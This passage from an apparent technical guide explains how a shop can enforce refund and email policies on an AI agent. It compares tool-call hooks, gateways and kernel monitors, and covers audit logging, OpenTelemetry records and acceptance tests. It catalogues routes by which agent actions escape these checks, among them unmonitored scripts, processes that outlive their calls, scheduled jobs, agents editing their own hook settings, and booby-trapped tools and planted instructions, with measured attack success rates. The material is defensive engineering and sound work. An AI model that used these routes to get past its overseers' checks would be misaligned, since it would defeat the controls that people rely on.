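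A shop that writes its own framework code can run its checks after the last change to the arguments, as in the `fill_amount` example, or forbid changing them. Ravi suggests that a tool might correct a bad argument to the nearest valid value, which is reasonable for a date in the wrong format. For money, it is safer to refuse the call and state the correct amount. The model then makes a new call that goes through every check, which takes one more turn.

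### A layered design for the shop

The shop can combine these parts in a short central function:

```python
STRICTNESS = ["allow", "hold", "refuse"]

def decide(call, run):
    adapter = ADAPTERS.get((call.server_url, call.name))
    if adapter is None:
        return "refuse"
    effects = adapter(call.args)
    verdicts = [rule(effect, run) for effect in effects for rule in RULES]
    return max(verdicts, key=STRICTNESS.index, default="allow")
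```

The list of adapters is also the list of known tools. It identifies each tool by its name and by its server's address, which the shop sets in its own configuration. Every rule returns `allow` for effects that don't concern it. One rule passes emails to a model and can return `allow` or `hold`. Another refuses anything with an `unknown` effect. The code that calls `decide` should fail closed, so that it refuses the call if an adapter crashes.

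| Tool call | Effect | Verdict | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` for A-1042 | None | Allow | The tool returns the order |
| `issue_refund`, 60 dollars | Pay 60 | Allow | The refund function checks the daily total and pays |
| `issue_refund`, 240 dollars | Pay 240 | Hold | A supervisor decides |
| `run_shell` with `shop-refund`, 240 dollars | Pay 240 | Hold | A supervisor decides |
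| `run_shell` with `close_tickets.py` | Unknown | Refuse | The model has to find another way |
| `send_email` with a doubtful promise | Send | Hold | A member of staff reads the email |

The refund function keeps the checks that depend on its own data. It confirms that any approval matches the exact refund, reserves the amount against the customer's daily total, and pays. These checks also protect the web form, which never calls `decide`. The shell needs a restriction that doesn't depend on reading commands, so the shop should run it without the payment provider's credentials.

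If a colleague later adds an `issue_voucher` tool, the hook rejects calls to it until the tool has an adapter. Once the adapter reports vouchers as `pay` effects, the 100-dollar rule applies to them unchanged. The daily limit doesn't automatically apply, because it is enforced in the refund function. The colleague also has to make the voucher code reserve each voucher's amount from the same daily total that refunds use.

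## Checking which actions reach the hook

The shop's `decide` function runs when the dispatcher is about to start a tool, so it can judge only what the dispatcher receives. Complete mediation requires a check on every payment and every email, whatever started it. Operating systems come close to this for files and network connections. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that a system call is the only legal way for a program to use the kernel, the core of the operating system. But a tool call is not the only way to send an email. A program that `run_shell` starts can send one using system calls alone, without involving the dispatcher again.

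### Actions without a tool call of their own

When the agent runs `python3 close_tickets.py`, the hook checks that command once, and the script may then make hundreds of changes. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of a project that requires tests before every commit. If the agent earlier wrote a script that commits code, a check on tool calls receives only the command that starts the script. Some processes also keep acting after the tool call has returned and the framework considers it finished.

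Claude Code has a sandbox that limits which files and network addresses such processes can reach. According to Anthropic, it applies to shell commands and everything they start, and the operating system enforces the file limits. It is off by default. The built-in file and web tools run outside the sandbox and follow the permission rules instead, so an administrator who wants to protect a file has to configure both. The sandbox's network proxy filters by hostname and doesn't decrypt traffic, so it could block the payment provider entirely but couldn't allow a 60-dollar refund while blocking a 240-dollar one.

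Model providers also run some tools, such as web search, on their own servers, so the framework never dispatches these calls. OpenAI's *Guardrails* states that tool guardrails in its Agents SDK apply only to function tools, which developers define with `tool()`. They don't apply to hosted tools or to the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying patches, even when these built-in tools run locally. A developer who attaches guardrails to every function tool may therefore leave the shell, probably the riskiest tool, without one. OpenAI's separate approval feature can pause shell commands.

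A hook may cover only some tools from MCP servers. According to Arcjet, a security vendor citing OpenAI's documentation, guardrails can cover tools from local MCP servers but not hosted MCP tools. If the shop registered its refund server as a hosted tool, refund calls would bypass the shop's guardrails, and the server would have to check them.

Sub-agents raise a similar problem. In OpenAI's SDK, one agent can hand a conversation over to another or call it as a tool. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the agent that writes the final answer. Input guardrails also run alongside the model by default, so a tool may already have run by the time one triggers. Tool guardrails apply to the tool they are attached to, whichever agent calls it. They don't run on handoffs, which the model requests like tool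 calls but the SDK handles separately. OpenAI also doesn't yet offer them directly for agents used as tools. If a nested agent calls a tool that needs approval, however, the outer run pauses. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect.

Claude Code's hooks, which also run inside sub-agents, cover every tool call in the loop except `EndConversation`. But Anthropic warns that cloud sessions don't read the settings file in a user's home directory, so a hook installed only there won't run in the cloud. A hook can also miss calls because of its matcher. According to Anthropic, a hook that matches `Bash` has also received commands from the `Monitor` tool since version 2.1.314, so it misses them on older versions. A sub-agent that runs in a different framework needs the hook installed there too.

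A framework often starts a local MCP server as a child process and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output. A gateway on the network doesn't receive these messages unless the team routes them through it. A hook in the framework receives the tool call, but the server then acts with its own credentials. Anything the server does at startup happens without a tool call, so it doesn't trigger the hook.

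MCP also has messages other than tool calls. A client can read a resource, such as a document, and a server can ask the user for information (elicitation). brewpirate's *Hooks Overview*, an unofficial guide, lists separate Claude Code events for elicitation, so a hook on `PreToolUse` alone doesn't cover it. Resources matter more for the shop, because its email rule starts to apply when the agent calls `read_customer_file`. If a server also offered customer files as resources, the agent could have a file's contents in its conversation while `file_read` was still false.

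### Fifteen paths and eight placements

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) put this kind of analysis into a table. They identified 15 paths by which an agent's actions take effect, with help from two AI models, and eight placements for a check, the first of which is no check at all. They then worked out which paths each placement covers.

In the table below, "blocked" means a network rule stops the action without consulting the policy, and "depends" means the result varies by installation. The column for checks inside the framework combines three placements with identical results: permission rules, permission rules plus a gateway, and a policy engine at the point of dispatch.

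| Path | Gateway for HTTP tool servers | The same, with other outgoing traffic blocked | All tool servers behind the gateway, other traffic blocked | Inside the framework | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the framework's memory | No | No | No | Checked | No |
| File or network operation issued directly by the framework's process | No | No | No | No | Checked |
| Process started by a tool call | No | No | No | Checked | Checked |
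| Direct network connection | No | Blocked | Blocked | No | Checked |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | No | No | Checked |
| Call to an HTTP tool server | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over standard input and output | No | No | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | No | No | Checked | Checked | Checked |
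| Tool-server call made from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Checked |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job submitted to a scheduler or background service | No | No | No | No | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | No | No | No | No | Checked |
| Effect of model output without a tool call | No | Depends | Depends | No | Checked |
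| Protocol message other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | No | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the framework | No | No | No | No | Checked |

Five paths bypass every check placed above the kernel: direct operations, local helpers, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their call, and requests from tool servers. No combination of hooks and gateways closes them. Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining such checks adds detail but not coverage, which seems too strong for the other ten paths. According to their table, a framework hook and a network block together would deal with both started processes and direct connections, though neither would deal with both alone.

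Some entries are also generous or doubtful. The table counts a started process as checked inside the framework because the hook approves the call that starts it, so `close_tickets.py` counts as checked even though the hook has no information about what the script does. Zheng and colleagues treat the same situation as a gap. The table marks direct operations as unchecked in the framework, and the paper's example is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files. However, a University of Vermont guide explains that Claude Code's permission rules govern those tools. The entry is more convincing for operations that the framework's process performs without dispatching any call.

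### Comparing decision records with kernel records

A check's log omits any action the check never received. Toyoda and colleagues therefore compared each check's decisions with a separate kernel-level record made by Tracee, a monitoring program. For each placement, a script replayed the same 15 actions without a language model. Seven were tool calls, and the other eight were file writes, process starts, network connections and attempts to read credentials.

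The actions covered only four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls over standard input and output, direct operations, and direct network connections. The other 11 rows of the table, including every "depends" entry, are based only on design analysis.

Before each measurement, the test issued an action that the policy had to refuse. It continued only if the check refused the action and the refusal appeared in the log, because measuring a check that was still starting up would have understated its coverage. After the run, a program matched the kernel record against the log of decisions. An action in the kernel record with no matching decision had bypassed the check. A refusal counted only if the kernel record contained no trace of the refused action.

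The results for hooks above the kernel matched the table. The plain gateway recorded decisions only for HTTP tool calls. Blocking other traffic stopped the two direct network actions, and routing the local servers through the gateway made it record decisions for their calls too. Checks inside the framework covered both HTTP and local tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. Adding a gateway in front of the HTTP servers didn't change that. A second agent framework produced the same counts with the plain gateway, which suggests that the hook's placement mattered more than the framework.

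For the kernel placement, Toyoda and colleagues used ActPlane, which Zheng and colleagues built. It checked seven of the eight other actions and stopped one of them, a process start. Because it monitors only certain kinds of system event, it missed one network message and all seven tool calls, although the table marks the tool calls as checked. The researchers therefore treat the kernel column as an upper limit on what such a monitor can cover. ActPlane also failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they tried, so a team should test a kernel monitor on its own machines before relying on it.

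Coverage also says nothing about the quality of a decision. An action counts as checked even if a badly written rule then allows it.

### Detail at the gateway, breadth in the kernel

A gateway can read that a call requests a 240-dollar refund for order A-1042, but it receives few of the agent's actions. A kernel monitor can record nearly all of them, but in far less detail. It might record that a process opened a file or connected to an address, but not which tool call or conversation led to this. If the connection is encrypted, it can't record the refund amount either. It also records processes unrelated to the agent.

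A network proxy can pass on only part of a request to the hook. In the system that *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) studies, the proxy passes on the request's destination and the top-level fields of its JSON body.

The shop should therefore split its rules. Checking the 100-dollar limit requires knowing the amount and the order, so that rule belongs in the hook or the refund function. The rule that only the refund service may connect to the payment provider can be checked with just a process and an address. It belongs outside the hook, because a hook couldn't enforce it on a running script.

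Zheng and colleagues estimated how many rules suit each level by examining the instruction files that 64 popular software projects write for coding agents. Of the 1,361 rules they found, 17 percent concerned reasoning or style, which an operating system can't check. Another 38 percent required inspecting file contents. Of the rest, 29 percent of all rules could be checked from a single system event, and 16 percent depended on several events, such as running tests before a commit. A kernel monitor that doesn't read file contents could therefore check fewer than half of the rules. Most of the rules that concerned system actions left out the exact commands or paths, so someone has to work them out for each project.

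With ActPlane, the agent writes concrete rules for its task, and the kernel enforces them on the agent's processes and everything they start. The agent can't weaken rules that an administrator loaded before it started. When ActPlane blocks an action, it gives the agent a reason, such as the need to run the tests first, whereas ordinary kernel controls return only a permission error. In the researchers' benchmark, ActPlane resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many rule violations as the alternatives, one of which matched patterns in tool calls. It slowed agent tasks by 1.9 percent. A rule that names a particular program doesn't cover another program that does the same work, though ActPlane can still check the files and connections the other program uses.

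### How AgentBouncer judges system calls

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, describe a system that decides on system calls before the kernel carries them out. Whenever a tool's process tries to open a file, start a program or stop another process, the kernel pauses it and passes the request to AgentBouncer. The system then goes through four steps and stops at the first that gives an answer:

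1. It reuses its earlier decision if a language model has already judged the same request during this task.
2. It compares the request with a fixed profile of 60 permitted patterns, such as reading the shared libraries that every program needs.
3. It checks whether the model has already approved a whole directory or group of web addresses that includes this one.
4. It asks the model, which receives the user's task, the tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the request itself.

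The model judges whether the request is necessary and whether it is safe. It refuses unsafe requests even when they would be useful. When the need is less clear, the model must be more confident that the request is harmless before allowing it. A refused system call fails with a permission error, but the rest of the tool continues, and the agent receives a note about the refusal with the tool's output.

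A system call for a network connection contains only an address and a port, which is too little to judge the connection by. AgentBouncer therefore forces all outside traffic through a proxy that decrypts web requests, so the model can read their URLs and contents.

Joos and Pradel tested this on 85 software tasks, each combined with four kinds of attack. Some attacks planted instructions in the task, while others hid harmful code in a tool, a script or the project's own files.

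| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Harmless tool calls that failed because of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% | |
| AgentSpec: fixed rules on tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% | 25.9% |
| Drift: a model compares tool calls with a plan | 83.5% | 67.1% | 1.0% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool: a model classifies each tool call | 11.5% | 1.2% | 71.6% |
| AgentSentinel: a model reviews system events afterwards | 33.8% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
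| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% | 0.25% |

Attacks hidden in a tool are the best evidence that checks on tool calls are not enough on their own. The tool did what it advertised but also silently did something harmful, so the call looked ordinary. These attacks succeeded 89 percent of the time against AgentSpec and every time against Drift, but only 7 percent of the time against AgentBouncer. LlamaGuard-Tool kept its overall attack success rate low by refusing most harmless calls as well. AgentSentinel sometimes identified the damage correctly but stopped the process only after a file was gone.

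An average task led to 28,167 decisions, of which the model made about eight. Joos and Pradel estimate that without the profile and the stored decisions, the model's decisions alone would take 25 hours per task. With them, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and less than half a cent to a task that otherwise took about a minute. That delay is acceptable for a coding agent working in the background, but awkward for a customer waiting in a chat. Leaving out the model and refusing everything outside the profile stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 8 percent of its tasks.

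Most of the 36 successful attacks involved steps that weren't clearly harmful on their own, such as reading a configuration file. The model also isn't shown what a program writes to a file, which can matter more than the file's name. Attackers can also influence some of the text the model reads, and attacks with planted instructions succeeded twice as often as the others.

AgentBouncer appears to use a Linux feature that passes system calls to another program for a decision. Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* says this feature is "explicitly not intended as a method implementing security policy" because of a time-of-check to time-of-use race. The details of a system call may change after the supervising program approves it and before the kernel acts on it, much as a colleague refunded an order while the agent's refund awaited approval. Joos and Pradel don't list this race among their system's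 limitations, but they do say that the system offers no formal guarantees and recommend combining it with strict limits on what the agent can access. The shop should treat AgentBouncer as an extra layer on top of those limits.

### Lessons from system-call interposition

Programmers have run into such races for decades. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) reports what went wrong during several rewrites of Janus, a tool that checked the system calls of untrusted programs. Most of those mistakes have close counterparts in hooks for tool calls.

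Janus at first kept its own record of which network connections a program had open. The record became wrong because the developers, who were experienced Unix programmers, had overlooked a system call that could change it, and nobody noticed for several years. The remedy was to query the kernel directly. A refund hook should likewise read an order's refunded total from the shop's database, since a tally of the agent's own calls would miss refunds made through the web form. Janus also tried to work out for itself which file a path referred to, and got it wrong. A hook that interprets shell commands repeats this mistake on a larger scale, because it has to predict what the shell will do.

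Garfinkel also warns about indirect paths, in which another program acts for the supervised one. The shop might have a service that emails every report saved in a certain folder. Any program allowed to write to that folder can then send email, even though no email rule mentions the folder.

Blocking features one at a time worked badly. The paper describes three attempts to make file links safe by forbidding certain operations, and each left a gap. Garfinkel had more hope for making programs act in ways that are easy to check, for example by having a trusted helper open files for them. Having a refund service make every payment applies the same idea.

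Refusals can cause harm too. Some programs start with full privileges and then drop them. When a monitor refused that step, many of these programs didn't notice and kept running with full privileges. Garfinkel therefore advises either allowing such steps or stopping the program. If the shop's agent had a tool that closed a customer's file, a hook that refused the call would leave the file open. Where possible, Garfinkel prefers to give a program its own copy of a sensitive resource, as KAIROS does with changed files.

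Newer tools have not solved these problems. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and Dionysiou found that earlier systems for intercepting system calls couldn't reliably catch every call.

### Tracing every route to an effect

A list of tools is a poor starting point for checking coverage, because it leaves out every route that has no tool. The shop should start from the effects it cares about:

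1. List the effects to protect.
2. For each effect, trace every route that leads to it, including scripts, sub-agents, tool servers and scheduled jobs. The 15 paths in the guardscope table make a useful checklist.
3. Mark the check on each route, and note what information that check receives.
4. Remove or restrict every route without an adequate check, using credentials, a sandbox or network rules.

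The shop has four effects to protect: paying customers, sending email, reading customer files and changing the check itself. Its list might look like this:

| Effect | Route | Check on the route | What the shop changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a customer | `issue_refund` | `decide`, then the refund function | Nothing |
| Pay a customer | `shop-refund` in the shell | `decide`, if it recognizes the command | Makes the program use the refund function |
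| Pay a customer | A script contacts the payment provider | None | Withholds the provider's credentials and blocks the connection |
| Pay a customer | A sub-agent in another framework calls the refund server | The refund function only | Gives that sub-agent no refund tool |
| Pay a customer | The model provider's servers call the refund server | The refund function only | Accepts connections only from the shop's own framework |
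| Send an email | `send_email` | `decide` | Nothing |
| Send an email | A script contacts a mail server | None | Blocks outgoing connections from the shell by default |
| Read a customer file | `read_customer_file` | `decide`, which records the read | Nothing |
| Read a customer file | An MCP resource | None, and the email rule never starts to apply | Offers customer files only through the tool |
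| Read a customer file | A script or local tool server opens the database | None | Runs both without access to the database |
| Change the check | The shell edits the hook or its settings | None | Stores them where the agent's account can't write |
| Any of these | A scheduled job runs after the conversation ends | None | Removes access to the scheduler |

Withholding the credentials closes more routes than any other change, because a script that finds an unguarded connection still can't pay anyone without them. Moving them to another process isn't enough. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested three agent frameworks and found that in all of them, one process could read another's environment variables, where passwords and keys are often stored. The shop should therefore run its refund function as a separate service, under its own account and preferably on another machine. A network rule can then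 let only that service connect to the payment provider.

A script might now contact the refund service directly, so the service itself has to enforce the supervisor's approval and the daily total. It should also require a credential that the framework holds and the shell can't read. Otherwise, a script could request refunds of up to 100 dollars without passing through `decide`, limited only by the daily total.

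The test system in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) has a similar layout. Tools run in a container that can be set up without its own network route. A guard checks each proposed web request, and a program outside the container sends the ones the guard approves. For the shop, `run_shell` would have no network access, and services outside the container would send emails and issue refunds.

Some routes may have to stay open. If the shell needs to download software from a public website, a hostname rule can allow that site but can't limit what a script sends there. The shop can't check that route well, so it should make sure the shell never has access to customer files.

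The list also goes out of date when a new tool server adds routes or a framework update changes which calls a hook receives, as happened with the `Monitor` tool in Claude Code. The shop should record the framework's version next to each check and recheck the list after every upgrade.

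## Recording calls and testing that the policy holds

Even if every route to an effect has a check, the check may give wrong answers or stop working after an upgrade. To notice this, the shop needs to record every decision, and to run tests before customers depend on the result.

### What a record should contain

Suppose the supervisor lowers the 240-dollar refund for the coffee machine to 120 dollars before approving it. A complete record of the call might look like this:

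```json
{
  "call_id": "toolu_07",
  "turn_id": "turn_31",
  "agent": "support-main",
  "customer": "C-5518",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "proposed": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240 },
  "executed": { "order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 120 },
  "verdict": "hold",
  "rule": "refund_above_100",
  "policy_version": "2026-12-01.2",
  "approver": "supervisor-14",
  "approver_decision": "edit",
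  "result": "paid, refund R-8810",
  "requested_at": "09:00:01",
  "decided_at": "09:12:20",
  "finished_at": "09:12:21"
}
```

The arguments appear twice because the call that ran differed from the one the model wrote. In a middleware stack, the outermost layer receives the arguments the model proposed, and the refund function receives the ones it runs with, so the shop should log in both places.

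Nobody can judge an old verdict without knowing which version of the policy applied. If the shop raises its limit to 150 dollars in January, a 120-dollar refund without an approver is a violation before the change and correct after it. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a policy engine whose log events each contain the policy's revision, the input and the result, and list the rules that applied if their author gave them identifiers. The engine can also store the results of functions whose output may change, such as web requests, so that somebody can replay the decision with the same facts. The shop would likewise need to record the order's price and earlier refunds as they stood at the time of the decision.

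The approver field should identify a person. According to Anthropic, Claude Code records whether a call was accepted or rejected and the source of that decision, such as a configuration rule, a hook or a user. The source distinguishes a human decision from an automatic one but doesn't identify the supervisor. The application also has to add the customer's identifier, because Claude Code's identity fields describe the credential that the application uses to call Anthropic, as Anthropic's *Observability with OpenTelemetry* explains.

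It is safer for the shop to write separate events with the same `call_id` for the decision, the supervisor's answer and the result, because a crash halfway through a call would leave no record if the shop wrote only one at the end. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026) lists separate events for the decision and the tool's result in OpenAI's coding agent. The hook should write these events itself rather than rely on the model to report them. *GENESIS* (Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in an agent system for research on mobile networks, where hooks write event logs that bypass the model's context.

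Claude Code times the wait for permission and the tool's execution separately, because a single duration would be misleading. The coffee-machine refund took 12 minutes and 20 seconds, but the tool ran for only one second.

### OpenTelemetry's conventions for tool calls

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting such records from many programs in one format. Its basic unit is the span, which records one operation's start time, end time and named attributes. Related spans form a tree called a trace. One trace can contain the model's reply, the check and the payment, even if they happened on three machines.

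For a tool call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span called `execute_tool`, followed by the tool's name. It covers only part of the shop's record:

| What the shop records | OpenTelemetry attribute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Call identifier | `gen_ai.tool.call.id` | Recommended if available |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Recommended |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Off unless the developer turns it on; one version only |
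| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Off unless the developer turns it on |
| Type of error | `error.type` | Required if the operation failed |
| Verdict, rule, policy version, approver | None | |

The conventions are still in development. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and no longer maintains the old page (OpenTelemetry, *Moved*). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. The shop should keep its own field names in its database and translate them on export, so a renamed attribute doesn't break its queries.

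Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking*, a proposal for agents that run on Kubernetes clusters, fills some of the gaps. Its `event.action` attribute records whether the check allowed or denied a call, while `event.outcome` records whether the check itself worked. A deliberate refusal is a `deny` with the outcome `success`, and a crashed check would have the outcome `failure`. A child span records the name of the deciding rule. If no rule allowed the call, the name is `default-deny`, and a marker distinguishes this built-in refusal from a rule that somebody wrote.

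In the proposal's example, a gateway refuses a call to delete a customer's data. The gateway's span has the status `ERROR`, but the agent's span for the same call has the status `OK`. Anyone who read only the agent's spans would conclude that the deletion succeeded. The shop should copy the verdict to the agent's span, or search for refusals only in the gateway's spans.

Microsoft's OpenTelemetry library has a guardrail span that belongs under the span of the operation the guardrail protects. The sample code starts this span with the decision `ALLOW` and changes it to `DENY` after the evaluation. If the guardrail crashed in between, the trace would presumably still contain `ALLOW`, so a developer who copies the sample should catch the crash and record it.

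The Kubernetes proposal and ai-tool-guard, a small open-source library, both mark refused calls as errors. This makes refusals easy to find, but they would then set off an alert on the error rate even though the policy was working. Such an alert should exclude errors with a `deny` verdict.

### Redacting records

Refund records contain personal data, and the emails contain more. By default, Claude Code exports tool names and durations but not arguments. With that default, the shop's log would record that a refund ran but not its amount, so nobody could use it to check the 100-dollar rule.

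For production systems that handle sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere, with its own access controls, and putting only a reference to it in the span. The shop could keep order numbers and amounts in the main record and the text of emails in restricted storage. Even if a team exports all content, the record may be incomplete because Claude Code cuts off long tool content at 60 KB by default.

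Redaction should be visible in the record. Open Policy Agent lists fields whose values it removes from a log event under `erased`, and those whose values it replaces under `masked`. An auditor can then tell whether somebody redacted an email address or the check never received one.

### Parallel calls and missing records

The log entries of parallel calls are interleaved. If the shop had not yet made its email tool require a `refund_id`, the earlier pair of calls might produce this:

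```text
09:00:01.120  turn_31  toolu_07  issue_refund  proposed
09:00:01.121  turn_31  toolu_08  send_email    proposed
09:00:01.134  turn_31  toolu_08  send_email    allow
09:00:01.139  turn_31  toolu_07  issue_refund  hold
09:00:01.410  turn_31  toolu_08  send_email    done
```

The call identifier links each log line to its call, and the turn identifier links calls from the same turn. With both, an investigator can find every email that went out while a refund from the same turn was on hold.

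Claude Code places a sub-agent's tool calls beneath the call that started the sub-agent, so the whole chain appears in one trace. It also passes the trace's identifier to shell commands, so a script can attach its own spans to the tool call that started it. A script that writes no spans adds nothing to the trace. Before version 2.1.214, according to Anthropic, events from places such as a permission callback could have the identifiers of the surrounding application's span instead of those of the agent's turn. Records of approvals are among those most likely to be affected.

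Records can be lost during export. The Claude Agent SDK sends logs and traces in batches, every five seconds by default. Killing the process loses the current batch, and a slow collector can cause losses even during a normal exit. Open Policy Agent retries failed uploads but drops events above a rate limit if the operator has set one. These losses are acceptable in performance data, but not in the only record of who approved a refund. The shop should write payment decisions to its own database before it pays, and send a copy to OpenTelemetry.

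Oathpost, the policy system that Shaw built and tested in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, saves an audit event before it returns each decision. Each event contains a hash of the previous one, as in Taneja and Weber's gate, so later changes can be detected. However, a call that never reached the check leaves no event.

Toyoda and colleagues found such calls with a separate kernel record. For refunds, the shop can use the payment provider's list instead and match it against its own records each night:

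- A payment without a decision bypassed the check, or the record is missing.
- A payment with a refusal means that something ignored the verdict.
- An approved refund without a result probably crashed or timed out, and the provider's list shows whether the customer got the money.

### Running a policy in observation first

In observation mode, a hook evaluates the policy and records its verdict, but the call always proceeds. This lets a team measure a new rule's mistakes before they affect customers. The record needs separate fields for the verdict and for what happened to the call, because otherwise somebody may later count calls that went through as blocked.

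Suppose the shop is considering two new rules for refunds. The first refuses a refund if the order's return period has expired. The second refuses it unless the agent has looked up the order in the same conversation. The shop runs both in observation for a week, in which the agent requests 1,000 refunds. Staff then label each request without seeing the verdicts and decide that the shop should have refused 38 of them. In these invented logs, no request breaks both rules:

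| Rule | Would refuse | Correctly | Wrongly | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return period expired | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Order not looked up | 20 | 3 | 17 | 15% |
| Both together | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% |

Precision is the share of refusals that are correct. The false refusal rate is the share of legitimate requests that the policy would refuse, and there were 1,000 − 38 = 962 of those:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{30}{50} = 60\% \qquad \text{false refusal rate} = \frac{20}{962} \approx 2.1\%$$

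Two in five refusals would be mistakes, even though the false refusal rate looks low, as it did for the model that judged emails. The policy would also miss 8 of the 38 bad requests.

Counting each rule separately shows that the second rule causes most of the false refusals. Without it, the false refusal rate falls to 3 in 962, or 0.3 percent, and the policy catches 27 bad requests instead of 30. The shop could also keep the rule and repair it. If most of the 17 mistakes involved customers who had written the day before, the shop could accept a lookup from any of the customer's recent conversations, then observe for another week.

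A week of logs is a small sample, so with 27 correct refusals out of 30, the first rule's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 74 to 97 percent. Labelling only the refusals would save work and still be enough to estimate precision, but the shop would learn nothing about the misses. Even a random sample of 200 allowed requests would contain only one or two of the eight misses.

Observing without blocking also let all 38 bad refunds go out that week, so the shop should do this only for new rules and keep enforcing the old ones. The logs also can't show how the agent would have reacted to a refusal, so it makes sense to start enforcing on a small share of conversations, and to hold calls at first instead of refusing them.

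The switch between the two modes needs protection too. Oathpost reads the mode from the policy and ignores any mode the caller claims. In the policy Shaw tested, however, a call with an unknown or wrongly capitalized role defaulted to observation mode, so misspelling a role was enough to let a forbidden call through. Putting a role in enforcement mode also didn't make it fail closed, which required a separate setting.

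### One policy at four interception points

Oathpost has a policy decision point, a single service that every interception point queries to check whether a call is allowed. A team with several kinds of agent can then write the refund rule once. But each interception point has to convert the call into a request to the service, and the conversion may lose or change details.

Shaw tested whether the same action gets the same result at four interception points: a wrapper around each tool, a gateway in front of an MCP server, a network proxy and a coding agent's hook. The test used 1,540 cases that the service could evaluate, most of them generated by a program. Shaw ran the whole set three times and compared the other three points with the wrapper on the decision, the verdict of every rule, any changes to the arguments and several other fields.

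| Interception point | Cases compared with the wrapper | Cases it could not carry | Only because of the test adapter | At least partly because of the product | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped tool | Baseline | 0 | | | 39.5 ms |
| MCP gateway | 345 | 1,195 | 878 | 317 | 91.8 ms |
| Network proxy | 1,173 | 367 | 0 | 367 | 54.7 ms |
| Coding agent's hook | 347 | 1,188 | 857 | 331 | 43.9 ms |

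All 1,865 comparisons agreed in every run. In the five cases missing from the hook's row, a number-handling defect prevented the hook from querying the decision service.

The agreement is not very surprising, because all four queried the same service. It shows that the translations were accurate for the cases they could represent, but two of the interception points could represent less than a quarter of the set. An interception point can't represent a case if its requests have no field for something the case contains. The product itself causes some of these gaps. For example, none of the three passes on the expiry time of the caller's credential.

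The test adapters, the programs that fed cases to each interception point, caused most of the gaps for the gateway and the hook. Shaw's adapter for the gateway had no settings for where each tool sends its data, so it couldn't carry cases about destinations, though a differently configured adapter could. Shaw attributed these gaps to the adapters by reading the source code, not by testing other adapters. The totals also depend on the choice of cases, more than half of which concerned network destinations, so they don't mean that the hook would miss 77 percent of an agent's real calls.

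In production, if a call reaches the decision service without a destination, Oathpost treats a rule about permitted destinations as not applicable and allows the call. An operator could therefore write such a rule, put it behind a gateway that lacks the necessary settings, and have no control over destinations. The audit record marks the rule as not applicable, so the shop should search its records for rules that never apply at one of its interception points.

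### Faults that leave the decision unchanged

Shaw also broke the interception points on purpose to check whether the tests would detect the faults. One fault, which affected 217 cases, removed a call's arguments before the decision service received them. The result differed from the wrapper's in 120 cases and matched it in the other 97. The tests caught those 97 only because they also compared the request the service received with the one the caller had made.

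Suppose a faulty gateway drops `amount_usd` from refund calls, and the rule for large refunds doesn't apply to a call without an amount. A 60-dollar refund still goes through, as it should, so a test suite with only small refunds would pass, and the fault would stay hidden until somebody requested 240 dollars. Comparing the recorded requests reveals the fault on the first refund of any size. Similarly, when Shaw made the network proxy drop the destination, comparing requests exposed all 131 affected cases, while comparing results exposed 46.

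The tests detected every injected fault that could have an effect, but those faults came from the test suite's own catalogue. The tests missed 73 of 149 small random changes to the source code of the interception points, though some of those changes had no effect on behaviour.

Comparisons can also miss errors that make both sides wrong in the same way. Oathpost evaluates every request with two policy engines and gives no decision if they disagree about which rules failed. This check exposed 228 of the 343 altered versions of the engines' code that Shaw could evaluate. But the engines share some code, and five such errors there were caught only because a person had written down the correct answer in advance. The shop's tests therefore need expected results as well as comparisons.

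Shaw built Oathpost, its test suite and the faults, and tested no other system, so the agreement may not carry over to products by other developers. The cases were synthetic, and no real coding agent took part. Others can recheck the calculations using the published data, but they can't repeat the experiments until Shaw releases the source code.

### What the checks cost in time

The median times were measured on one laptop and include saving the audit event to a database. The gateway took more than twice as long as the wrapper, and its slowest 1 percent of decisions took at least 140 milliseconds. Refused calls took about as long as allowed ones, so most of the extra time came from the gateway itself rather than from forwarding the call. The hook's figure excludes the time a coding agent needs to start it.

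FORGE's median verdict took less than a millisecond, measured from the agent's side, but the setups differ too much for a direct comparison. Even 92 milliseconds would hardly be noticeable next to a model's reply, which often takes seconds, but the delay would add up in a script that makes hundreds of checked requests in a row.

### Acceptance tests

A real model may not request a forbidden refund when a test needs it to, so the shop should replace the model with a script that returns fixed tool calls. It also needs a fake payment provider and a fake mail server that record everything they receive. Each test can then compare the effects with the log:

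```python
def test_large_refund_waits(shop):
    call = {"order_id": "A-1042", "amount_usd": 240}
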